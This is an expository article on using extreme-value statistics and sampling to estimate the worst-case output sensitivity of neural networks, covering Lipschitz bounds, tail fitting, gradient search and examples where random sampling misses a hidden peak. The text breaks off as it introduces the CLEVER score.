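# Extreme-value statistics for estimating the worst-case output sensitivity of a neural network

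## The largest output change and how it is estimated from samples

The worst-case output sensitivity of a neural network is the largest amount by which its output can change when its input changes by no more than a fixed small amount. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function turns inputs such as images or sensor readings into useful outputs. Even an accurate image classifier can switch to a wrong label after a change to the image that no person would notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Average accuracy on test data reveals little about a network's vulnerability to them, so an engineer putting a network into a vehicle or a control system also needs a figure for the worst case.

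The largest output change usually cannot be computed exactly because the space of inputs is so large. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count 784 input coordinates for the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set, 3,072 for the small photographs of CIFAR and 150,528 for the larger ones of ImageNet. Even a grid with only ten values per coordinate would have 10^784 points for MNIST. Many methods therefore evaluate the network on a sample of inputs and use the largest changes in that sample to estimate the largest change overall.

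### The quantity S(ε)

Take first a regression network f, which returns a single number, and let Ω be the set of inputs of interest, for instance all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The worst-case output change is

S(ε) = sup { |f(x) − f(x′)| : x and x′ in Ω, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε }.

The symbol "sup" means the least upper bound. If f is continuous and Ω is closed and bounded, some pair reaches that bound, and S(ε) is a maximum.

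The double bars denote a norm, a way to measure the size of a difference between inputs. The two most common norms in this literature are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single coordinate difference. They can give very different sizes for the same change, so a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is specified. If every one of 784 pixels shifts by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.1 and its ℓ2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If only one pixel shifts by 0.1, both sizes are 0.1.

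A classifier returns a label, or a list of scores from which it picks one, so the plain difference |f(x) − f(x′)| no longer fits. *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* (Hu, Shah and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a loss D(f(x), f(x′)) that grows as the outputs disagree more strongly, and proposes the maximum of this loss over all pairs at most ε apart as a measure of robustness. A count of label changes would be uninformative. If Ω is connected and the network assigns at least two labels in it, any path between points with different labels must cross a boundary, and two points on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. A pair with different labels therefore exists for every ε above zero. The graded loss distinguishes a network that passes gradually from one label to the next from one that changes abruptly from one confident answer to another.

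In S(ε) both inputs can be anywhere in Ω, so the problem is global. Most work on adversarial examples treats a local problem, in which one input is a fixed example, usually an image from the test set, and only the other moves within ε of it. Hu and colleagues object that the local version examines only the neighbourhoods of the available data and needs the correct label of each example, which nobody has for inputs far from the data. S(ε) is the largest of all the local maxima, so the worst result over a test set cannot exceed it. A drawback of the global version is that most points of Ω do not depict anything, and whether a large change between two patches of noise matters depends on which inputs the network receives in use.

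### From the steepest slope to an upper bound

The oldest route to an upper bound on S(ε) runs through the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair in Ω. Every pair that counts toward S(ε) has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and so

S(ε) ≤ Lε.

For a smooth function on a convex domain, one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, L equals the largest norm of the gradient. The output difference between x and x′ is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the dot product of ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) with (x − x′). Hölder's inequality caps that dot product at ‖∇f‖_q · ‖x − x′‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the output difference is at most ‖x − x′‖_p times the largest gradient norm on the segment. Gradients are therefore measured in the ℓ2 norm when distances are in the ℓ2 norm, and in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute partial derivatives)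 when distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. Weng and colleagues state this result and extend it to networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at zero, by using one-sided directional derivatives in place of the gradient.

Convexity matters because, if Ω has a gap, the segment between two points may leave the domain, and the function can differ across the gap by more than the slopes inside Ω would allow. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that L is in general at least as large as the largest gradient norm, and equals it on a convex domain.

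How loose the bound Lε is depends on ε. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common building block of networks, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. (Luo and colleagues correct an earlier published value of 1.) Its output changes most between the inputs −ε/2 and ε/2, so S(ε) = tanh(ε/4). At ε = 1, the true value is 0.245 and the bound is 0.25. At ε = 10, the true value is 0.987 and the bound is 2.5, even though the sigmoid's outputs span a range of only 1. A steep slope forces a large output change only if it persists over a distance comparable to ε.

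### Witnesses, rates and certificates

A method for studying S(ε) can end in three kinds of claim, which support different decisions.

A **witness** is a specific pair of inputs at most ε apart. The difference between their outputs is a lower bound on S(ε), which anyone can check by evaluating the network on both inputs. The bound holds however the pair was found, whether by luck, by search or from a faulty theory.

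A **statement about rarity** bounds how often large output changes occur when inputs come from a stated distribution. An example is that, with 95% confidence, the outputs differ by more than some threshold for fewer than 0.3% of random input pairs. This does not bound S(ε), because a very rare pair can have a very large output difference.

A **certificate** is a proof that S(ε) does not exceed a stated value, or that no perturbation below a stated size changes a label. The product Lε is a certificate if L is a proven upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant, but only an estimate if L is guessed or sampled.

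Sampling gradients can overstate the size of perturbation that a classifier is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose a classifier gives scores f₁, …, f_K and prefers class c at the input x₀. Its label stays the same as long as every margin f_c − f_j remains positive. Weng and colleagues prove that this holds for every perturbation whose size is below the smallest of the ratios (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j, where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the margin against class j. A safe lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation therefore requires an upper bound on L_j, but sampling gives a lower bound, since the largest sampled gradient norm can't exceed the true maximum. If the margin is 2 and the true constant is 4, perturbations below 0.5 are provably harmless. A tester who finds a largest sampled norm of 3 will report 0.67, though the theorem gives no guarantee between 0.5 and 0.67. If an attack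 finds an adversarial example, the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the smallest harmful one. The CLEVER score, covered in a later section, replaces L_j with a statistical estimate.

### What independent draws establish

Suppose a tester draws pairs independently from a fixed distribution, say x uniformly from Ω and x′ uniformly from the part of Ω within ε of x, and records the output change Y = |f(x) − f(x′)| for each pair. Let F(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. Some conclusions about Y need no theory of tails, provided the draws are independent and the distribution stays the same. The simplest exact formulas also require F to be continuous, so that ties have probability zero.

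The next draw exceeds the largest of n earlier draws with probability 1/(n + 1), because the n + 1 values are interchangeable and each is equally likely to be the largest. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, use this rule to explain why the largest error on a test set is a poor estimate of the largest possible error. More generally, the largest of m new values exceeds the largest of n old ones with probability m/(n + m). After 1,000 draws, another 1,000 therefore have a one-in-two chance of producing a new maximum. These probabilities average over both the old and new samples. For a particular observed maximum, the true chance of exceeding it is a fixed number that may be larger or smaller than this average.

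**The largest output change in 59 draws exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.** The probability that all 59 values are at or below that percentile is 0.95^59 = 0.0485, so at least one exceeds it with probability 95.15%. With 58 draws, that probability is slightly below 95%. The rule is a case of the distribution-free tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1941. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula, in which any ranked value of the sample can serve as the limit. By that formula, a tester who uses the second-largest value to reduce the effect of a single outlier needs 93 draws.

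Nuclear engineers use the 59-run rule when they simulate accidents. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) drew 1,000 batches of 59 values from a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is about 28. Around 940 of the batch maxima exceeded that percentile, close to the 952 that theory predicts. But the maxima ranged from 22 to 132, so an analyst who ran one batch might have reported 30 and a colleague 100. They also note that the choice of 95% for both the percentile and the confidence level is partly convention, since the same 59 runs exceed the 98th percentile with a confidence of about 70%. The maximum of 59 draws is very probably above a high percentile, but the rule doesn't establish how far above it is, or how far below the true maximum.

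**A sample with no large output changes gives an upper confidence limit on their probability.** A pair of inputs is a hit if its output change exceeds a threshold t fixed in advance. If hits have probability p, then n independent draws contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence limit is the p at which this probability falls to a chosen error level γ, which gives p = 1 − γ^(1/n). For n = 1,000 and a one-sided error level of 5%, the limit is 0.30%, close to the common approximation 3/n. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval uses γ = 0.025 and is 0.37%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the one-sided formula for audits of software that flags machine-written text, and calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 cases with no hits. The paper's cautions also apply to pairs of network inputs: the sample size must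 not depend on the results, related cases violate the formula's independence assumption, and the limit is not the probability that the hit rate has some value.

Finding no events in a sample is also weaker evidence when the event is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a language model, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without harm multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. The same calculation applies to large output changes.

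None of these rules can determine S(ε). Suppose a network's output is flat except for a spike where it jumps by 100, and a random pair reaches that spike with probability one in a billion. A million draws miss the spike with probability 0.999, and every statement above remains correct. In high dimensions, the region near a maximum often occupies a tiny share of the volume, as the next section shows for a function whose maximum is known.

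### Extreme value theory

Estimating values beyond a sample requires an assumption about the part of the distribution that the sample did not reach. The assumption in extreme value theory, that the tail thins out in a regular way, is fairly weak and often plausible.

The block maximum M_n is the largest of n independent draws of Y. It is at most y exactly when all n draws are, so P(M_n ≤ y) = F(y)^n. The endpoint y* of the distribution is the largest value Y can take, and it equals S(ε) if f is continuous and the sampling distribution gives some weight to every region of permitted pairs. As n grows, F(y)^n goes to zero for every y below y*, so M_n approaches y* and its distribution collapses to a single point. To get a limiting distribution that is not a single point, one has to rescale M_n by subtracting a number b_n and dividing by a positive number a_n, both of which change with n.

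For example, let M_n be the maximum of a block of n independent draws from the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. M_n has the distribution function y^n and lies, on average, 1/(n + 1) below the endpoint. The rescaled difference n(M_n − 1) converges in distribution as n grows, because P(n(M_n − 1) ≤ z) = (1 + z/n)^n tends to e^z for negative z.

The central theorem, which bears the names of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, concerns all distributions for which such a magnification works. If constants a_n and b_n exist for which (M_n − b_n)/a_n converges to a non-degenerate limit (one not concentrated on a single point), that limit belongs to one of three families, the Gumbel, the Fréchet or the reversed Weibull. A single formula covers them, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

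G(y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }, valid where the square bracket is positive.

Here μ is the location, σ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape. The shape decides the type of tail:

- With ξ > 0 the limit is of the Fréchet type. The tail is heavy, and large values have no upper limit.
- With ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(y − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel type, whose tail falls off roughly exponentially.
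- With ξ < 0 the limit is of the reversed Weibull type, and the distribution stops at the endpoint μ − σ/ξ. Since ξ is negative, this lies above μ.

The uniform variable has ξ = −1. When the reversed Weibull family is written on its own, its "location" parameter is the endpoint, but the GEV location μ lies below the endpoint, so readers need to check which of the two a paper reports.

The central limit theorem covers averages from any distribution with finite variance, but this theorem applies only when suitable constants exist. Statisticians then say that F lies in the domain of attraction of a GEV distribution. *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the parameters of Generalized Extreme Value distribution* (2024) describes the exact criteria as technical conditions on how fast the tail decays. For negative ξ, the endpoint y* must be finite, and the probability of landing within a distance s of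 it must shrink like s^(−1/ξ), up to slowly varying factors. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) observe in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that most well-known distributions meet the condition for some ξ.

Extreme-value theory assumes that block maxima, suitably rescaled, converge to a non-degenerate limit, and neural networks can violate this assumption. If a network clips its output and a positive fraction of input pairs produces exactly the largest possible change, the probability that the block maximum equals that change approaches one as the block grows, and no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit. A smooth limit law can also at best approximate the distribution of the largest gradient norm of a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces on a bounded domain and its gradient norm therefore takes only finitely many values.

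A finite endpoint does not imply a negative shape. If the tail thins fast enough toward the endpoint, as with P(Y > y) = exp[−y/(1 − y)] on the interval from 0 to 1, the limit is Gumbel even though Y never exceeds 1. Weng and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that a bounded quantity must have a limit distribution with a finite right end. Junike and Oesting correctly conclude that the shape is at most zero for a continuous error on a closed, bounded domain.

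Block maxima discard a good deal of data, since a block may contain several large values and only one survives. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold u. Under the same condition on the tail, the excess over the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u ≤ z | Y > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξz/σ_u)^(−1/ξ), for z ≥ 0.

The shape ξ is the same as for the block maxima, but the scale σ_u depends on the threshold. For negative ξ the endpoint is u − σ_u/ξ. Inverting the formula also gives percentiles beyond the threshold, which are less sensitive to ξ than the endpoint is. The following table shows the results for several shapes when u = 1 is the 99th percentile of the output change and σ_u = 0.1.

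| Shape ξ | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| −0.25 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| −0.1 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.23 | 1.46 | none |

A modest error in ξ barely changes the estimated 99.9th percentile, but it changes the estimated endpoint by a factor that grows without bound as ξ approaches zero. Samples therefore give a much more reliable estimate of the change expected once in a thousand pairs than of S(ε).

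### Fitting the tail

The usual way to find μ, σ and ξ from data is maximum likelihood: choose the values under which the observed maxima would have been most probable. For m block maxima y₁, …, y_m, write t_i = 1 + ξ(y_i − μ)/σ. The method then maximizes

−m log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log t_i − Σ t_i^(−1/ξ)

over all parameters for which every t_i is positive. (The case ξ = 0 has its own expression.) For negative ξ the side condition excludes any endpoint below a value already observed. The fitted endpoint therefore always lies above the largest observation. It can still lie below S(ε).

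That same side condition complicates the statistics, because the range of possible data depends on the parameters, while the standard proofs assume it is fixed. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) summarizes the regimes that Richard Smith described in 1985. For ξ above −0.5, maximum-likelihood estimates behave in the ordinary way. Between −1 and −0.5, they generally exist but have unusual error distributions. Below −1, the method tends to fail because the likelihood grows without bound as the candidate endpoint approaches the largest observation. Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, found a gap in Smith's argument and proved that the errors are asymptotically normal for ξ above −0.5. The estimates converge to the true values for ξ above −1, provided that the search stays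 within a bounded region of parameters with ξ above −1. A textbook confidence interval around a fitted endpoint is therefore justified only for some values of ξ, and even there the proof assumes that the data follow the GEV distribution exactly, which real block maxima do only in the limit.

With a fixed budget of evaluations, larger blocks bring each maximum closer to its limit law but leave fewer maxima to fit. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) describes the result as more variance for large blocks and more bias for small ones. The choice of threshold u involves the same trade-off for excesses. The fitted shape parameter can also have the wrong sign. Junike and Oesting report that standard estimators often return a non-negative shape for network errors that must have a finite endpoint, and they construct an estimator that is always negative. This corrects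 the sign, but the distance between the endpoint and the largest observation is still an extrapolation.

### Steering the search

Independent draws spend most of their effort on pairs whose outputs barely differ. Two standard procedures direct the effort toward large differences.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the best-known form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a random walk that visits points in proportion to a chosen density π. From the current point v the walk proposes a new point w with probability density q(w | v), and accepts it with probability

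min{ 1, [π(w) q(v | w)] / [π(v) q(w | v)] }.

If the walk rejects w, it stays at v and counts v again. Once the walk visits points in proportion to π, this rule keeps it doing so, because moves between any two points occur equally often in both directions. Suppose the ratio is below 1. Moves from v to w then occur at the rate π(v) q(w | v) times the ratio, which equals π(w) q(v | w). The walk always accepts moves from w to v, so they occur at the same rate. The rule uses only ratios of π, so it doesn't require π's normalizing constant.

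A search over input pairs can use a π that grows with the output change, for instance in proportion to exp(Y/T) with T = 0.1. If proposals are symmetric, so that the two q terms cancel, the walk always accepts a pair with a larger change. It accepts a pair whose change is smaller by 0.1 with probability 0.37, and one whose change is smaller by 0.5 with probability 0.007. Accepting some smaller changes lets the walk leave a minor peak. The balance argument holds only in the long run, and a short walk may never reach the region that contains the largest change. Successive points also depend on one another and no longer come from the original distribution, so the three rules for independent draws do not apply to them. Hu and colleagues use a fitted GEV density as π, a design that a later section examines.

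Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the slope of the loss directly. Hold x′ fixed and write g for the gradient of D(f(x), f(x′)) with respect to x. In the ℓ∞ norm, one step replaces x by

Clip( x + a · sign(g) ),

where a is the step size, sign(g) replaces each coordinate of g by +1, −1 or 0, and Clip moves any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from x′ back to the edge of the allowed range. (If Ω limits the pixel values, a further clip enforces that too.) Take x′ = (0.50, 0.50), ε = 0.10, x = (0.55, 0.42), a = 0.03 and g = (2, −0.1). The step leads to (0.58, 0.39), and the clip returns the second coordinate to 0.40. To first order the loss rises by a times the sum of the absolute values in g, or 0.063 before the clip, and no other step of the same ℓ∞ size could raise it more. This is the ℓ1 gradient norm from the Lipschitz bound again.

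Hu and colleagues add random noise to x before each run of PGD steps. Without the noise, a run would start at x = x′, where a loss such as the squared difference has a gradient of zero, so the first step would not change the input. Repeated steps climb to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest, and any pair along the way is a witness. If PGD finds no large change, there may be none, or the cause may be gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are flat or misleading at almost every input even though harmful perturbations lie close by.

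## A function whose maximum is known

Extrapolation from samples is easiest to judge on a function whose largest value is known beforehand. Take the unit ball in d dimensions, which contains all points x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 in the ℓ2 norm, and let

g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖².

The function g stands for any measure of sensitivity that a tester wants to maximize, such as the output change of a pair of inputs or the gradient norm at a single input. This function is a very easy case, with a single smooth peak of height 1 at the centre and a value of 0 on the surface. A tester who does not know this draws n points uniformly from the ball and records g at each.

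### How far the best draw falls short

Call 1 − g(x) the shortfall of a draw. It equals ‖x‖², so the shortfall is below t exactly when the point lies within √t of the centre. A ball of radius √t fills a fraction (√t)^d of the unit ball, and therefore

P(g > 1 − t) = t^(d/2).

Comparing this with the general form t^(−1/ξ) near a finite endpoint gives ξ = −2/d.

The probability that all n draws have a shortfall above t is (1 − t^(d/2))^n. Setting this to one half gives the median shortfall of the best draw, (1 − 2^(−1/n))^(2/d), which is very nearly (ln 2/n)^(2/d).

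| Dimension d | Shape ξ | Median shortfall, best of 1,000 | Median shortfall, best of 1,000,000 | Draws for an even chance of a shortfall below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 | 7 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0.23 | 0.059 | 69,000 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 7 × 10^49 |
| 784 | −0.0026 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 7 × 10^391 |

The last row has dimension 784, the same as an MNIST image. The best of a thousand draws typically has a value of 0.018, although the maximum is 1, and a million draws raise it only to about 0.036. Half of all draws lie within 0.001 of the surface, where g is close to zero. Halving the gap between the best value and the maximum takes 2^(d/2) times as many draws, a factor of 32 in ten dimensions and about 10^118 in 784.

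Other functions share the exponent d/2. *Stochastic Global Optimization* (Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky, 2016) traces it to results that Laurens de Haan and Zhigljavsky obtained independently in 1981 for any function that has a single optimum and is quadratic near it. (Most of this literature minimizes, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (Meunier, Legheraba and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a wide class of smooth functions with one optimum, the expected shortfall lies between two constant multiples of n^(−2/d) for large enough n.

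Sampling pairs of inputs doubles the dimension, to 1,568 for MNIST images. If the peak were quadratic in every coordinate, the shape would be −1/784 and the median shortfall of the best of 1,000 pairs would be 0.99. The two inputs that attain S(ε) will often be exactly ε apart, on the boundary of the permitted set, and sampling does even worse in that case. Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, calculate how many draws are needed for linear functions, whose maxima always lie on the boundary. In ten dimensions, coming within 5% of the maximum with 95% probability takes 8.9 million draws from a ball. It takes 1.1 × 10^13 draws from a cube if the function is the sum of all coordinates, which peaks at a corner.

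However, the number of draws needed depends on how many directions the function varies in. On the same cube, a function of one coordinate needs 59 draws to come within 10% of its maximum with 95% probability, whatever the dimension. This is the 59-run rule again, since the top 10% of the height corresponds to the top 5% of the coordinate's range. A network that responds to only a few directions in its input is easier to test than one would expect from its pixel count, but the tester has to know that it responds to only a few.

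Replacing random points with more evenly spread ones does not help much. Polyak and Shcherbakov tried a million points on the sum of 20 coordinates, whose maximum is 20. Random draws reached 11.9 on average, a Sobol sequence (a deterministic list of evenly spread points) reached 10.9, and a regular grid reached 6.7. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, found the effect of such sequences negligible once 2^d is comparable to or larger than the number of evaluations, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million evaluations, 2^d reaches that number at about 20 dimensions. As late as 2016, Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky had expected such sequences to speed up random search dramatically.

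### What extrapolation can recover

The tail of g is a best case for extreme value theory. Let u be a threshold and s = 1 − u its distance from the maximum. A draw that exceeds u does so by more than z with probability (1 − z/s)^(d/2). This is exactly the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = −2/d and σ_u = 2s/d. Its endpoint, u − σ_u/ξ, equals 1 for every threshold. A fit to the largest values therefore has sampling error but no approximation error, and in principle it can recover the maximum even if no draw comes near it.

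The size of the sampling error depends on the dimension. The usual formulas for it hold only for ξ above −1/2, which for g means d > 4. If a candidate endpoint lies a distance e below the true one, any observation between the two is impossible under the candidate. The proof by Bücher and Segers requires the probability of such observations to vanish faster than e². For g that probability is e^(d/2), which vanishes faster than e² only if d exceeds 4.

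The theory thus fails in the cases where a tester needs it least. In two dimensions, the largest observation is already an excellent estimate of the maximum, because its shortfall shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n of an ordinary statistical error. A tester who also wants the shape parameter ξ can use a moment estimator by Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan, which has asymptotically normal errors for every ξ, according to *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the parameters of Generalized Extreme Value distribution*.

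Above four dimensions, *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* (Drees, Ferreira and de Haan, 2004) gives the standard error of the fitted shape as (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, provided the threshold is high enough to make bias negligible. To distinguish a shape of −2/d from zero by two standard errors, a tester needs k = (d − 2)² excesses. That is 64 in ten dimensions, 9,604 in a hundred and about 610,000 in 784. Every draw from g can serve as an excess, because the formula holds down to u = 0. For a real network, only the top values qualify. If these are the top 1%, the tester needs about 61 million draws in 784 dimensions.

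Even then the estimate is imprecise. Two standard errors either side of the true shape give a range from −0.0051 to 0, which corresponds to endpoints from about 0.5 to infinity. Reducing the endpoint's standard error to a tenth of the endpoint would take about 15 million excesses. With far fewer than 610,000, the fit usually cannot rule out an unbounded tail, because bounded and unbounded tails are so similar over the range where most draws fall. In 784 dimensions, the chance of a value above 0.018 is 0.00081, compared with 0.00085 for an exponential distribution, which is unbounded, with the same mean.

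Estimators that avoid the shape parameter have the same problem. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) proposed a simple endpoint estimator for tails that have a finite endpoint although their shape is zero. Junike and Oesting apply a later, general estimator of this kind to network errors. It adds a gap to the largest observation. The gap is the (k + 1)-th largest value minus a weighted average of that value and the k − 1 values below it. For g in 784 dimensions, the gap is about (ln 2)/d, or 0.0009, for any moderately large k, so the estimator returns about 0.019 from 1,000 draws. It converges to the true endpoint as the sample grows, but getting close here would take an unattainable number of draws.

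Knowing the exponent in advance changes the picture. Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky recommend this route, since estimating the exponent takes "astronomically large" samples while the theory often supplies it. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, describes an interval due to de Haan that uses only the two best values. For a maximum, with M₁ and M₂ the largest and second-largest values, it runs from M₁ to

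M₁ + (M₁ − M₂) / [(1 − p)^(−2/d) − 1]

and covers the true maximum with a probability that approaches 1 − p. For g with 1,000 draws and p = 0.05, the upper end is on average 1.02 in two dimensions, 5.2 in ten and 19 in 784.

The interval is wide because it is calculated without 998 of the values. If the tester knows that the power law with exponent d/2 holds over the whole range, the mean of g is 2/(d + 2) times its maximum. In 784 dimensions the tester can then multiply the sample mean by 393, and 1,000 draws give the maximum with a standard error of 3%. But the multiplication also magnifies any error in the assumed form. The function 1 − ½‖x‖² − ½‖x‖⁴ also has a quadratic peak of height 1, so its exponent is d/2 too. Near the surface it rises 1.5 times as steeply as g, and the same calculation puts its maximum at 1.5. A theorem about a function near its peak doesn't justify assuming the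 same form in the thin shell near the surface, where the draws are.

### A cone that random draws miss

Now add a cone of radius 0.5 and height 2 at the centre of the ball:

h(x) = g(x) + max(0, 2 − 4‖x‖).

Outside the radius 0.5 the two functions are identical. Inside it h climbs steeply, and its maximum is 3.

In two dimensions the base of the cone covers a quarter of the disc, and a handful of draws will usually hit it. In ten dimensions it fills 1/1024 of the ball. A thousand draws have a 62% chance of hitting it at least once, but a typical hit lies close to the edge, where the cone adds only 0.13. In 784 dimensions the base fills 0.5^784 of the ball, or about 10^−236, and a billion draws have about a 10^−227 chance of hitting it.

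Any procedure that estimates the maximum from n random points and their values receives the same data from g as from h unless a point lands in the cone's base, so it returns the same estimate for both. The maxima are 1 and 3, so the estimate is off by at least 1 for one of the functions, and an interval that covers both maxima must be at least 2 wide. A cone of any height can have the same base, so no finite interval computed from the samples can be valid for every function of this kind. This holds for every estimator, block size and threshold, because samples that miss the base are identical for all these functions. Ruling out the cone requires information beyond the samples.

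Extreme value theory still holds for h. Near the tip, h falls by about 4 per unit of distance, so P(h > 3 − t) is about (t/4)^d and the shape parameter is −1/d, compared with −2/d for g. But this tail appears only in samples large enough to include points from the cone. With only a billion draws, a tester fits the tail of g and gets the wrong endpoint for h, even though a second billion draws would confirm the fit.

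A sample can also miss a feature that is less steep than this cone. Polyak and Shcherbakov construct a function on a ball of radius 100 whose slope never exceeds 1. It descends gently across nearly the whole ball to −0.5 on one side, and drops to its minimum of −1 in a cap of height 1 on the opposite side. In 15 dimensions the cap holds roughly 10^−15 of the ball's volume. They point out that estimators based on the ordered sample values will predict a minimum near −0.5.

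Random sampling can miss a small target in low dimensions too. de Carvalho's test functions include the Easom function, which is almost flat on a square of side 200 except for one narrow dip to −1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lowest of 10,000 random values averaged only −0.33, and it took 500,000 draws to bring that average to −0.96. Taking enough draws to solve the problem is feasible in two dimensions but not in 784.

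### What could rule the cone out

If a tester has proved that the slope never exceeds L, the function can rise by at most Lr over a distance r. With L = 2, the exact limit for g, the value at the centre can exceed the values at radius 0.5 by at most 1. This rules out h, whose slope reaches 5. It does not rule out a cone of height 0.5 on the same base, which would keep the combined slope within 2 and raise the maximum to 1.5. The draws would miss this cone too. To be useful, the limit must be small relative to the radius of the region the draws leave unexplored. In 784 dimensions that region is most of the ball, since the nearest of 1,000 draws lies about 0.99 from the centre.

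Sampled gradients cannot provide such a limit, because h has the same gradients as g at the sampled points, with norms of at most 2. A later section describes a staircase function whose slope the CLEVER score misses in much the same way.

A tester could assume that the tail has a known form, and that the power law with exponent d/2 continues from the sampled values to the endpoint. This assumption rules out the cone. It is true for g, where it gives the right answer from 1,000 draws, but it is false for h, and no feasible number of random draws can reveal this. For a network, the tester would need a reason, based on the network's structure, to believe the assumption.

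The gradient of g is −2x, so a step of a quarter of the gradient halves the distance to the centre. Starting from the best of 1,000 random draws in 784 dimensions, five such steps reduce the shortfall from 0.98 to 0.001, which no practical number of random draws could achieve. On h, the same search enters the base of the cone at once and reaches a value of 1.35 by the third step, which proves that the maximum of h exceeds 1.

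Meunier and colleagues study a method that doesn't need gradients. It averages the positions of the best draws and evaluates the function there. They prove that for large samples this beats keeping the best draw. For g in 784 dimensions, the average of the ten best of 1,000 points has a shortfall of about 0.1. This example favours the method, because g peaks at the centre of the ball and any ten random points average out near the centre. Meunier and colleagues also warn that with several peaks the average may land between them.

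Steering does not guarantee success either. The gradient search would miss a narrower cone, of radius 0.1 with its tip 0.5 from the centre, because its straight paths from random starting points pass it at a distance of nearly 0.5. In the example with the thin cap, the slope leads away from the true minimum from almost every starting point. Some search methods guarantee eventual convergence by mixing in uniform draws, for instance with probability 1/j at step j. Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky calculate that, in the worst case, such a search needs about 10^238 points to hit a ball of radius 0.1 in a three-dimensional unit cube with 90% probability, whereas plain uniform sampling needs about 550. They conclude that without further assumptions uniform sampling is the best choice in the worst case. A steered search does better only to the extent that the slopes it follows lead toward the maximum.

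**The weights of the network.** A tester who has the weights knows the function even where no draw has landed. The simplest way to use them is to compute the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then multiply these factors. The product is a proven slope limit. It assumes that the differences one layer stretches most are also the ones the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true, and Weng and colleagues note that the resulting bound is often very loose. With a limit of 50, a hidden cone of radius 0.5 could still be up to 25 high. A later section describes tighter proofs and the number of evaluations that a certificate requires without the weights.

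## CLEVER: the steepest gradient around one image

Slope limits proven from a network's weights are often very loose, so some researchers estimate the steepest slope from samples instead. They use extreme value theory to allow for steeper slopes that the samples missed. The best-known result of this approach is the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker must alter a particular image to change the label the network gives it.

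### Slopes between pairs of points

The approach began in global optimization, the search for the highest or lowest value of a function. Many search algorithms use the Lipschitz constant L to rule out regions where the optimum can't lie, so they need a value for L before they start. One old method estimates L by multiplying the largest slope between successive evaluations by a safety factor. With this estimate, the search misses the optimum of some single-variable functions, however large the factor is.

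Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, used a statistical fit instead. They draw n random pairs of points, compute the absolute slope |h(x) − h(y)| / |x − y| for each pair and keep the largest. They repeat this m times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the m maxima. Their estimate of L is the fitted distribution's location parameter, which is its endpoint. Zhang (1997), in the thesis summary *Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation*, points out that estimating L is itself a global optimization problem.

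The method works easily in one dimension. Take h(x) = sin x on the interval from −1 to 1, whose steepest slope is L = 1, at zero. The slope between two points u and v near zero is about 1 − (u² + uv + v²)/6, so for small t, the probability that a random pair's slope falls short of L by less than t is about 5.4t. The uniform distribution has the same type of tail, with ξ = −1. The best of 1,000 random pairs typically falls short of L by only 0.0001, so the fit needs to correct very little.

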